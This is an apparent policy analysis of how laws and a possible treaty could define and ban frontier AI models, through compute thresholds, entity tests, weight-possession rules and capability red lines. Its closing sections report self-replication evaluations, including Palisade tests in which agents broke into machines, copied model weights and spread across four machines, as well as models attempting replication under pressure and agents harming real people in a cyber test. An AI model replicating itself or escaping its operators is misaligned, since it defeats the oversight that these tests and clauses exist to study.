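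Under the FRONTIER Act, a laboratory with no revenue would have basic transparency and incident reporting duties from the day it crossed the compute threshold. But even if it spent $5 billion, it would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an outside auditor, because those duties apply only to developers that meet both the spending and revenue thresholds for the large tier.

A new official in the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The bill directs this official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though such advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold.

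The one-way rule makes sense if the main concern is burdening small companies, because cheaper chips bring more of them over a fixed threshold every year. Adjusting only for cheaper chips is enough for a reporting law, but a ban would also have to be adjusted for better methods, so its drafters should not copy the FRONTIER Act's update clause.

Drafters should also proofread the compute limit. The July text prints it as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. In a treaty with several official languages, it would be sensible to write the number in words as well.

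| Law or bill | Trigger and number | Who measures | Who updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Training computation above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Provider, which notifies the Commission | Commission |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP and the type of output | Provider | Commission |
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for fuller duties | Developer | State legislature |
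| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and further conditions | Developer | Government, by decree |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological data; clusters of 10²⁰ per second | Company, which reported to the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning | Developer | State agency, from 2027 |
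| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10²⁶ operations; two tiers of revenue and spending | Developer | Commerce Department official, upwards only |

In every row, the developer does the first count. The rows differ much more on who can change the threshold. In the EU and South Korea, an official can change it. A 2025 US Senate bill would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but it would have taken effect only if both houses of Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

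### One model under three laws

Suppose a company trains a text model with 600 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 600 billion × 25 trillion, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. It had $200 million in revenue last year and has spent $2 billion on AI development over three years.

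| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model crosses the line | A ninth of the way through the first run | During reinforcement learning | During reinforcement learning |
| Size of developer | Irrelevant to the presumption | Below the $500 million test | Large |
| Main consequence | All the systemic-risk duties | Basic transparency and incident reports | Published safety framework and yearly outside audit |
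| If the company never releases the model | Probably not covered | Still covered | Still covered |

The last row reverses the order of strictness, with the American definitions covering models earlier than the EU AI Act does. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says the Act leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The American definitions apply to anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to, and the FRONTIER Act's safety frameworks must cover the decision to use a model internally. A drafter who fears loss of control would prefer the American starting point because it does not depend on release.

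The result differs if two companies share the work. Suppose the first company publishes the weights after the main run, at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a second company does the reinforcement learning. In the EU the first company is responsible. The second has used only 22 per cent of the original computation, less than the one-third that would make it a provider.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the first company's model is below the limit and the second company's is above it, because the total for a model includes the original run. It is less clear whether the second company is a frontier developer. The bill covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the limit, and the second company used a fifth of that quantity itself. If only its own computation counts, neither company has any duties, though together they have made a frontier model. Developers could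 evade a ban with this gap by dividing a forbidden run between them. The clause therefore has to specify whose computation counts, and the safest choice for a ban is to count all the computation used to train the model, whoever performed it.

### Covering the developer instead of the model

Some of these problems would disappear if the law applied to companies rather than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Under their illustrative threshold, the rules would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A legislature could instead count only spending on computation.

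Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that model definitions quickly become outdated. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

They also expect the counting to get harder. If a model goes on learning after release, its training total may grow with every day of use. A covered model might also invent a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a new model that stays under the limit. The legislature would have to decide whether the new model counts because a covered one helped to invent it, and whether it still counts if people did half the inventing. States could answer differently, so the same model could be covered in one state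 but not in another.

Other dangers arise from a company as a whole rather than from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that a foreign government then steals, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might own a highly capable agent that lacks information about pathogens and a weak model that contains a good deal of it, and the risk would come from using them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because one bad internal process can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve medicines product by product, by contrast, because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

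Entity-based rules also remove the need to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. A covered developer could report at fixed intervals on any major new capability it had found in any of its systems, and report big decisions in between.

One objection is that a company could split itself up to keep each part below $1 billion. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count affiliates to prevent this. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat linked firms as one, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

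They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. They say that large developers would still need their own rules, but admit that "we do not have any very good answer" to the risks from everyone else. They write that strict limits on using and possessing powerful models might then be necessary, but that these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without intensive cooperation between states.

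A spending threshold also becomes outdated, though perhaps more slowly in practice than a compute limit, because the leading companies keep spending more. If the cost of a given capability falls to one-sixtieth of its current level in three years, as moderate estimates imply, a capability that costs $1 billion today will cost about $17 million. A spending test would still cover the richest developers but miss those that had caught up with today's frontier.

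A treaty that defined models by their developer's revenue or costs would face a further difficulty, because a state laboratory may have no revenue and a secret budget, and its costs are hard to compare with those of a company in another country. A government is also unlikely to let a rival audit its defence ministry to check such figures, though inspectors can count the chips in a building.

An entity test would also work poorly as the basis for a ban. If a treaty barred only large developers from training advanced models, small ones could legally do the same work. The test could be useful for monitoring, however. A state could agree to admit inspectors to any organisation above a certain size, whether or not a particular run had reached the monitoring threshold, and the inspectors would see the series of small runs that the MIRI draft fails to add up. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss hybrid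 tests, in which training one model above 10²⁶ operations brings all of a developer's risky activities under the rules. A treaty could use that version without examining developers' finances.

### What a wrong inclusion costs

SB 53 requires covered developers to have safety frameworks, incident reporting, internal governance and whistleblower protections. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes these requirements as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. If the definition covers a harmless model, its developer loses some staff time but can still train and sell the model. California's legislators could therefore accept a rough numerical threshold in the definition.

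Newer bills in Congress would make mistakes in coverage more serious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act with two other bills. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and the revised version contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so a developer covered by mistake would have to wait for a licence it shouldn't need.

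The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It would also let CAISI, the department's AI standards centre, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. This power could work as a compute limit set by an order to a company rather than by the statute. The government would also have emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

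Under all of these schemes, a developer with a harmless model can normally go ahead eventually. Under a ban, it can't unless an exception applies. For example, a university group might use 9 × 10²³ FLOP to train a medical model and another 2 × 10²³ to generate synthetic data. A ban with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit the model only if the compute used to generate the data counted towards the total.

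Failing to cover a dangerous model would also be a worse mistake in a ban than in these laws. If SB 53 misses one, its developer is still liable under ordinary law for harm it causes, and the legislature can widen the definition the following year. Under a ban, widening the definition afterwards would be too late. The EU could also publish its guidelines on what counts as a general-purpose model a year after passing its law, whereas developers subject to a ban would need that guidance before the first training run that might be a crime.

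## Prohibiting the possession, release or transfer of model weights

National laws mostly put duties on the company that trains or sells a model. But the weights can last for years and pass to people who did not train the model, so a treaty could also forbid states and people from holding, publishing or sending abroad certain weights. The treaty would have to identify those weights, which is difficult because anyone who has the file can alter it in minutes and still have a working model.

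### When an altered model is still the banned one

The simplest way to identify banned weights is to list each file's hash, a string of 64 characters that a standard program calculates from the whole file. In practice, two different files never have the same hash. An inspector could scan a disk for matches without knowing anything about AI.

Fingerprint matching fails when someone wants to avoid a match. If the holder changes one weight in a trillion by the smallest possible amount, the fingerprint becomes completely different, but the model behaves as before. The holder can also reorder the artificial neurons within a layer, along with their connections, which changes the order of the weights in the file but not the model's calculations. Many ordinary users also change the fingerprint, without trying to evade detection, when they compress a model by rounding its weights (quantization) so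 that it fits on a smaller machine.

A descent test instead checks whether a model was made from a listed one. The most detailed legal text of this kind is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export rule that the government abandoned before companies had to comply. One of its notes, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), keeps foreign-made models under export controls after fine-tuning, quantization or other changes.

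The rule also covers some distilled models, which share none of the original's weights. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations use unpublished data from a single other model, the developer must add the operations spent generating that data to the new model's total. If the other model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations that trained it too. Suppose a company uses 10²⁴ operations to train a small model entirely on answers from a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶. The small model's total is then more than 2 × 10²⁶, so the rule controls its weights. The company could avoid adding these operations by publishing the answers first.

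To show that one model descends from another, inspectors need training records or a resemblance between the two models' weight files. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so an examiner with both files can often see the relationship, but distillation leaves no such trace.

An examiner without records could put thousands of questions to the suspect model and compare its answers with those of the listed model. This might expose a distilled copy, but it might also lead the examiner to accuse an innocent developer, because models trained on much the same internet text often answer alike. A developer who did copy the listed model can retrain the copy to answer differently. Testing for a dangerous ability instead of a resemblance would avoid the question of origin, but the treaty would then be banning a capability rather than a particular set of weights.

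| What someone does to a listed model | File fingerprint | Descent | Comparison of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it | Match | Match | Match |
| Rounds the weights | No match | Match | Usually a match |
| Fine-tunes it | No match | Match, with records or both files | Depends on how much the behaviour changed |
| Merges it with another model | No match | Match, if the clause sets a minimum share | Uncertain |
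| Distils it into a new model | No match | Match only if the clause counts training data | Possible match |
| Trains an equally able model independently | No match | No match | Possible false match |

A clause based on descent might cover "the weights listed in the annex, and any weights made from them by training, rounding, merging, removing parts or training on their outputs". Read literally, this would ban a tiny translation program distilled from a listed model, along with any model later made from it. The clause could instead presume that a descended model is banned, and let the holder rebut this by submitting the model for testing. The drafter would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof when a model is found with no records of its origin.

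Fingerprints are much more useful for showing that a model is permitted than for showing that it is prohibited. If a data centre may run only models on an approved list, its operator gains nothing by altering a model's file, because the fingerprint would no longer match. A treaty could use a list of approved fingerprints for the large sites it monitors and a descent test for everything else.

### The American export control of 2025

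The US rule required an export licence for the weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It was the first export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). The rule defined "weights" as any value learned during training. The count of operations included fine-tuning but not collecting or preparing data. The rule also applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law.

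Officials would normally have refused a licence unless the recipient was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries and territories. Companies headquartered in those places could have held the weights without a licence almost anywhere except China and other arms-embargoed countries, if they stored them securely. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified these strict rules on the grounds that weights are easy to copy. A terrorist group that obtained the file once could keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and it would be hard to stop the file from spreading further.

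The storage conditions show what a duty to guard weights might look like in a treaty. The weights had to be on dedicated devices, and every connection to them needed a monitored limit on outgoing data. If a connection was fast enough to send out the whole file within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte file, that speed is about 63 kilobytes per second, far slower than a home internet connection.

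Published weights were exempt. The bureau knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". A developer therefore needed a licence to send a large model to one company in Brazil, but not to post it publicly online. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, argues that such exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. This criticism is fair if the rule was meant to stop dangerous models from spreading, but less so if it was meant to stop rivals from obtaining models that their developers wanted to keep secret.

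Models derived from published ones were also exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the training total, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.) If one company published a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a second added 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the resulting model would be above the limit, but the second company could export it freely.

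Another exemption raised the threshold automatically as stronger models were published. Closed models were exempt if they were trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model. The reasoning was that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. This exemption suits an export control, but in a ban it would let any developer raise the limit worldwide by publishing a stronger model.

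The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the threshold was about double the training computation of the most advanced models, so the rule covered no existing model. Grok-3 passed the threshold a month later. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Steptoe reports that the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations. Neither objection was about how the rule defined weights, and that definition was never tested in practice.

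The bureau has since gone back to regulating hardware. A November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese companies from abroad, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Possession, public release and transfer abroad

A ban on possession would be broader than a ban on release or transfer. It would cover a thief, a laboratory that keeps a model for its own use, and a student with a copy on a laptop. Large companies would probably comply, because they need data centres, staff and customers, any of which could reveal a violation. A student's private copy would be harder to find, because the police would have to search personal computers and would usually have no reason to suspect one person more than another.

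Authorities don't need searches to detect violations of a ban on public release, because the weights are published openly, often under the violator's own name. The threat of punishment could therefore deter companies. But a developer that breaks the ban loses control of the weights immediately. If a developer has shared the weights with only a small group, Barnett thinks the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, though they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. A release ban also does nothing about a model that escapes its operators before release.

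A ban on transferring weights abroad lets each state keep its own models and is meant to stop other states from obtaining them. It is a natural choice for a group of allies, as in the US rule, but countries with no frontier developers would have little reason to sign it. Border checks could not enforce it, because a one-terabyte file can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Governments would have to rely instead on security at the places that store weights. The US rule also deliberately let foreign customers use controlled models over the internet, so a transfer ban of that kind restricts who holds a model much more than who benefits from it.

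*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The same limit applies to bans on possessing, releasing or transferring weights, which are strongest while a few organisations hold the weights and each has something to lose by breaking the ban.

### Why a state cannot prove that it has deleted a model

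Suppose a treaty orders a government to destroy every copy of a dangerous model. The government invites inspectors from a rival state, wipes the servers in front of them and hands over the disks. The inspectors can confirm that the copies they were shown were destroyed, but not that no other copies exist.

Normal training practice makes this worse. Barnett explains that developers train frontier models on many chips that hold copies of the weights, and that they save many intermediate versions. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded everything the software did, someone might still reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off. The developer could do this far more easily than a spy, because it owns the hardware. A copy of a leading open model takes up about one terabyte, and keeping it hidden requires no building, power supply or maintenance.

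Even a state that obeys an order to delete a model's weights can't prove that it has done so. Its rival may then keep a copy as insurance, and the first state, expecting this, has a reason to keep one too. The order could still stop companies from selling access to the model and make any later use of it clearly illegal, but it could not give either government confidence that the model was gone.

This problem is part of Barnett's case for an early ban. If a dangerous model exists anyway, Barnett's minimum response is to monitor what its developer runs and watch for attempts to smuggle the weights out, though someone may have smuggled them out before the monitoring began. Inspectors would then check use instead of possession. They could do this at large data centres by allowing only approved models, but probably not on small clusters.

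### Models that exist when a treaty begins

The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use and restricts only their further training. Barnett defends this by arguing that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. Banning possession, as Miotti's 2023 draft does for models above its limit, would mean asking everyone who had downloaded such a model to delete it.

If the treaty allowed models finished before it took effect, developers would hurry to complete their largest training runs while governments were ratifying it. A drafter could prevent this by setting an earlier cut-off date, such as the day governments announce the talks. Developers might then claim that a new model was an old one. To rule that out, the treaty could require them to deposit the fingerprint of every existing model by the cut-off date. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights, but nobody could later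 produce a different file that matched it.

The treaty needs to treat open and closed models differently. Governments cannot recall an open model, so the treaty can only regulate what people do with it, for instance through the lower limit on post-training. Few parties hold the weights of a closed model, so the treaty could let its developer keep selling access but forbid it to publish or transfer the weights, and require it to guard them under rules like those in the US text.

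Barnett's assumption about existing models may also stop being true. The longer negotiations take, the more capable existing models will be when the treaty takes effect, and testers may discover years later that one of them can do more than anyone thought. The treaty therefore needs a procedure for removing models from the permitted list. Removal would have a real effect on closed models, but very little once a model's weights had been published.

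### Whether to allow open release

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out much of the case for open release when it exempted published weights. Small research groups can study the safety of open models and develop defences against cyberattacks. Small companies can build products that big developers lack the expertise to make, and the bureau says many of the best translation applications come from such companies. Governments and outside researchers can also examine an open model without depending on what its developer chooses to show them.

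The case for restricting open models is that people can remove their safeguards. The US telecommunications agency NTIA warned in 2024 that people can do this by fine-tuning a model, and can then distribute the altered version. It added that users can get round safeguards in closed models too, though open ones have significantly fewer to begin with. The agency advised monitoring open models, including how far they trail closed ones, and comparing the results with thresholds set in advance. The United States has remained permissive. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August 2026 that the government's voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models apparently leaves out open-weight ones.

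Much of the disagreement is about what a restriction would change. The bureau thought controlling models behind the frontier would be useless because equivalents would be available from foreign sources. This objection is strong against one country acting alone, but weaker against a treaty that binds every country with a leading developer. Even that treaty would come too late for models whose weights are already online.

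The lag between open and closed models determines how much time governments would have. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if American developers stopped. Chinese companies now publish the strongest open models, which at the end of 2026 are still some months behind the best closed ones. Comparing training computation would suggest a much longer lag, since the open model GLM-5 used about a seventieth of the computation estimated for Grok 4. A ban on releasing models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered GLM-5.

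Supporters of open release can use the lag between closed and open models to argue for waiting. Closed models show what open ones will probably be able to do some months later, so testers could find a dangerous ability while its developer still controls the weights, and governments could wait until then to ban the release of similar models. But the treaty body would have to act within those months, much faster than states added the Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules.

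## Prohibiting specified dangerous capabilities

A capability ban covers any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, regardless of how its developer trained it or where its weights came from. It would apply to a small biology model with that capability, even if the model took too little computation to fall under a compute limit, but not to a very large translation model without it. The ban also wouldn't need tightening each year as training comes to require less computation, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if it took less computation to train.

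*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a forum post, makes the legal case for banning the abilities that would lead to a catastrophe, such as replication or systematic deception, because a ban defined by the catastrophe itself can only apply after it happens. It also calls for limits as exact as those for nuclear material, where 8 kilograms of plutonium is a "significant quantity". Without such limits, it predicts, policymakers will settle for compute caps, and company lawyers will find ways around them. But a model's abilities are harder to measure consistently than the mass of plutonium or the toxicity of a chemical, because its test score depends on the testers' tools, time and skill.

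### What the proposed red lines cover

The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing that March, sets red lines on five subjects, which are replication or self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception. An account of the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes them as a ban on developing systems that can do these things.

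The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but doesn't specify what they should be. The campaign's page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, gives examples without endorsing them and lists more than 300 prominent signatories, including a former head of the OPCW. The signatory organisations include Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.

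The two lists mix three kinds of rule.

| | Beijing statement | Examples from the Global Call's page |
|---|---|---|
| What a system can do | Copy or improve itself without human approval and help; substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction; carry out costly cyberattacks on its own; consistently mislead designers or regulators about these dangers | Replicate or significantly improve itself without authorisation; help develop weapons of mass destruction; disrupt critical infrastructure; keep running when people need to shut it down |
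| What a system does | Take actions that unduly increase its power | None |
| What people do with it | None | Nuclear launch decisions, killing without human control, mass surveillance, impersonation, abuse of children |

One example on the campaign's page combines a capability with a use. It covers systems that are more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations.

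The campaign calls the first group "AI behaviours", but the difference between an ability and a behaviour matters in a treaty. A model that can copy itself violates a capability clause as soon as it exists, but violates a behaviour clause only when it tries to copy itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two and reports an earlier experiment in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when researchers put them under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down an agent's services while researchers watch whether it copies itself. Such results depend heavily on the situation researchers invent, so an inspector couldn't use them to show that a model would never replicate elsewhere.

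Power seeking is the hardest of the Beijing lines to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI site, suggests banning actions that leave a system substantially more able to achieve goals in the future. Read literally, this would cover an agent that rents a faster server to finish a customer's work. The post describes self-replication as easier to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

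### Autonomous replication

To spread without human help, an AI system would have to obtain computing resources, copy model weights to them, start a working copy and keep it running. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a set of tests called RepliBench around these steps. RepliBench has 20 groups of tasks, including buying computing time from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Testers score each task separately.

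According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time across 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing resources, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified and that a model that passes them might fail in real conditions.

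A model can also have a high average score on separate steps but a low chance of completing them all. If it had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four steps, and the chances were independent, it would complete the sequence only 13 per cent of the time.

Researchers at Fudan University tested the sequence more directly. They gave an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, access to another machine to see whether it could set up a working copy of itself there. Air and colleagues report that it succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts. The agent didn't have to find a machine or break into one, so the result covers only the copying step.

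*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) counted the Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate themselves and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't, and therefore called the capability "speculative". The review included only studies found by August 2025.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research filled part of the gap with a test in which agents had to break into a machine, copy a model's files to it and start the model so that it answered requests, all in one run. The company-hosted models could not copy their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

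| Model | Runs | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 33% | 27% |

In a separate experiment, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B attacked a second machine, the copy there attacked a third, and so on across four machines on three continents. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. This is much stronger evidence that current models can replicate than either earlier study provided. But the researchers told the agents to do it, and the target machines were easy to break into and had no further defences.

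A drafter could turn the steps into a clause like this one, in which the numbers are placeholders:

> No Party shall develop, possess or release an AI system, or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so, if in at least 10 per cent of attempts under the test rules in Annex A, and without human help, the system:
> (a) obtains computing resources that its operators have not given it;
> (b) copies its own weights, or those of another general-purpose AI model, to those resources;
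> (c) starts a working copy there; and
> (d) keeps that copy running for 72 hours while defenders try to remove it.

Part (a) protects ordinary cloud software, which routinely starts extra copies of a program on machines its operator has paid for. Part (b) mentions other models because Opus 4.6 installed a working model on another machine in most runs of the Palisade tests, and a clause limited to a system's own weights would not have covered this.

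Without part (d), the clause would have banned Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, along with Qwen models that anyone can download. Part (d) narrows the clause to copies that are hard to remove, which most worry people who fear loss of control. The Palisade targets had no defenders, so those results are weak evidence of how many models would violate the full clause.

### Help with chemical or biological weapons

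For weapons, a model's dangerous capability is how much it adds to what a person could do without it. Researchers measure this with an uplift trial, which compares how well two groups do the same task when one uses the model and the other uses only the internet. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of 76 experts, also recommends testing the AI system on its own, but for manipulation rather than weapons.

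In one AISI trial, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a biology experiment, compared with those without one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also reports that novices with a model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. These results are better evidence of dangerous capability than a biology quiz, but someone with a feasible plan would still need materials, equipment and practice to make a weapon.

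The researcher Righetti suggests working backwards from a trial that would leave policymakers in no doubt, such as one testing whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Scholefield and colleagues explain that this trial is hypothetical. A real one would have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills, so even a clause prohibiting capabilities would rely on a proxy.

A clause might prohibit "any AI system that, with its safeguards disabled, at least doubles the share of people without specialist training who complete the tasks in Annex B, compared with similar people using only the internet". AISI reported odds, which don't convert to shares at a fixed rate. Suppose 10 out of 100 people succeed with the internet alone. Multiplying their odds by 4.7 would raise the number to about 34, so the model would be illegal. If 50 succeed with the internet alone, the same multiple gives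 about 82, which is less than double, so the model would be legal. The drafter therefore has to set the difficulty of the tasks as well as the threshold.

The clause must also allow medical uses. A model that helps a beginner correct a failed experiment is also useful to students and hospital laboratories. AISI found that the best models already score almost 90 per cent higher than human experts on such questions. Drafters could permit these models for vetted laboratories, just as they could allow toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, but a model that leaked from a laboratory could help novices anywhere.

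Several participants at The Future Society's meeting preferred to apply the biological and chemical weapons conventions to AI through court rulings, because those treaties already exist and rival powers are unlikely to negotiate new ones. According to the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the OPCW began compiling a list of possible misuses of AI for chemical weapons in March 2026, a list that could help in drafting an annex of test tasks.

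### What companies do at their own thresholds

AI companies already set capability thresholds for themselves. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to define intolerable risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. In practice, a company that reaches one of its thresholds usually adds safeguards and carries on. OpenAI's rule for the highest level of cyber capability is closer to a ban, because it requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security.

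According to the campaign's page, companies' own 2025 assessments of the biological risk from their newest models ranged from medium at Anthropic to high at OpenAI. Both companies kept selling models. Copying the companies' thresholds into a treaty without the option to add safeguards would therefore turn a rule about precautions into a ban on products already in use.

Companies can also change these thresholds on their own. Air and colleagues describe how Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a reason to apply stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. Measured success rates at replication rose sharply over the same period, though the changes don't show that either company considers replication harmless. Under a treaty, such a change would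 need other states' consent.

### Choosing the test conditions

The scope of a capability clause would depend mostly on the annex that sets the test rules. For instance, a pass mark has to specify how many attempts a model gets. RepliBench results often give the chance of at least one success in ten tries. A model with a 50 per cent chance over ten tries may succeed only about 7 per cent of the time on a single try, while one that succeeds in a third of single tries has a 98 per cent chance over ten. The ten-try measure is more relevant when an attacker can try repeatedly without being noticed and needs only one success, but the single-try rate matters more when a defender would notice the first failure.

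The annex also has to account for chance in test results. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of the 36 runs in which it didn't refuse. Its true success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent, so the test could not show whether it exceeded a limit of 40 per cent. Testers would need about 340 runs to reduce the uncertainty to five percentage points either way. If a ban required the lower end of the range to exceed the limit, developers would benefit from small, imprecise trials, but if the upper end were enough, such trials could lead to bans on harmless models.

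The tools a model is permitted to use in a test can change its score even if its weights stay the same. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the software around one model, including its instructions and tools, and raised its score on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best version also reached a certain level of performance with only 13 per cent of the computation the ordinary version needed. A model could therefore pass inspection and exceed the limit a month later because someone else had written a better program to run it. The annex could require testers to use the best tools available and to repeat the tests each year, but the developer would bear the risk that other people's improvements push its model over the limit.

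Testing models with realistic tools can itself be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber test because real attackers have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Replication tests are even more dangerous, because a model that passes one outside a closed network has actually escaped.

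Who runs the test matters because a developer facing a ban wants its model to fail. Participants at The Future Society's meeting strongly favoured testers fully independent of industry. These testers would need access to the weights, as well as the public service, to try training and tools that the developer hadn't used. Secrecy is a further obstacle between rival states. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, and a government may be unwilling to show a rival which biological skills it considers most dangerous. An international body could hold the questions and report only the results, but states would then have to accept a ban based on a test they couldn't examine.

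Published proposals differ on whether safeguards count when deciding if a model is prohibited, which may be the most important choice. The Beijing statement concerns how much a system increases people's ability to design weapons. The red line in The Future Society's report forbids AI systems to produce responses that help people make weapons, and the report suggests technical filters to prevent this. A model that could give such help but reliably refuses to would be legal under that red line.

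GPT-5.4, for example, refused to take part in more than half of the runs, so counting refusals as failures reduces its success rate from 33 to 15 per cent. A limit of 20 per cent would ban the model only if refusals were excluded from the calculation.

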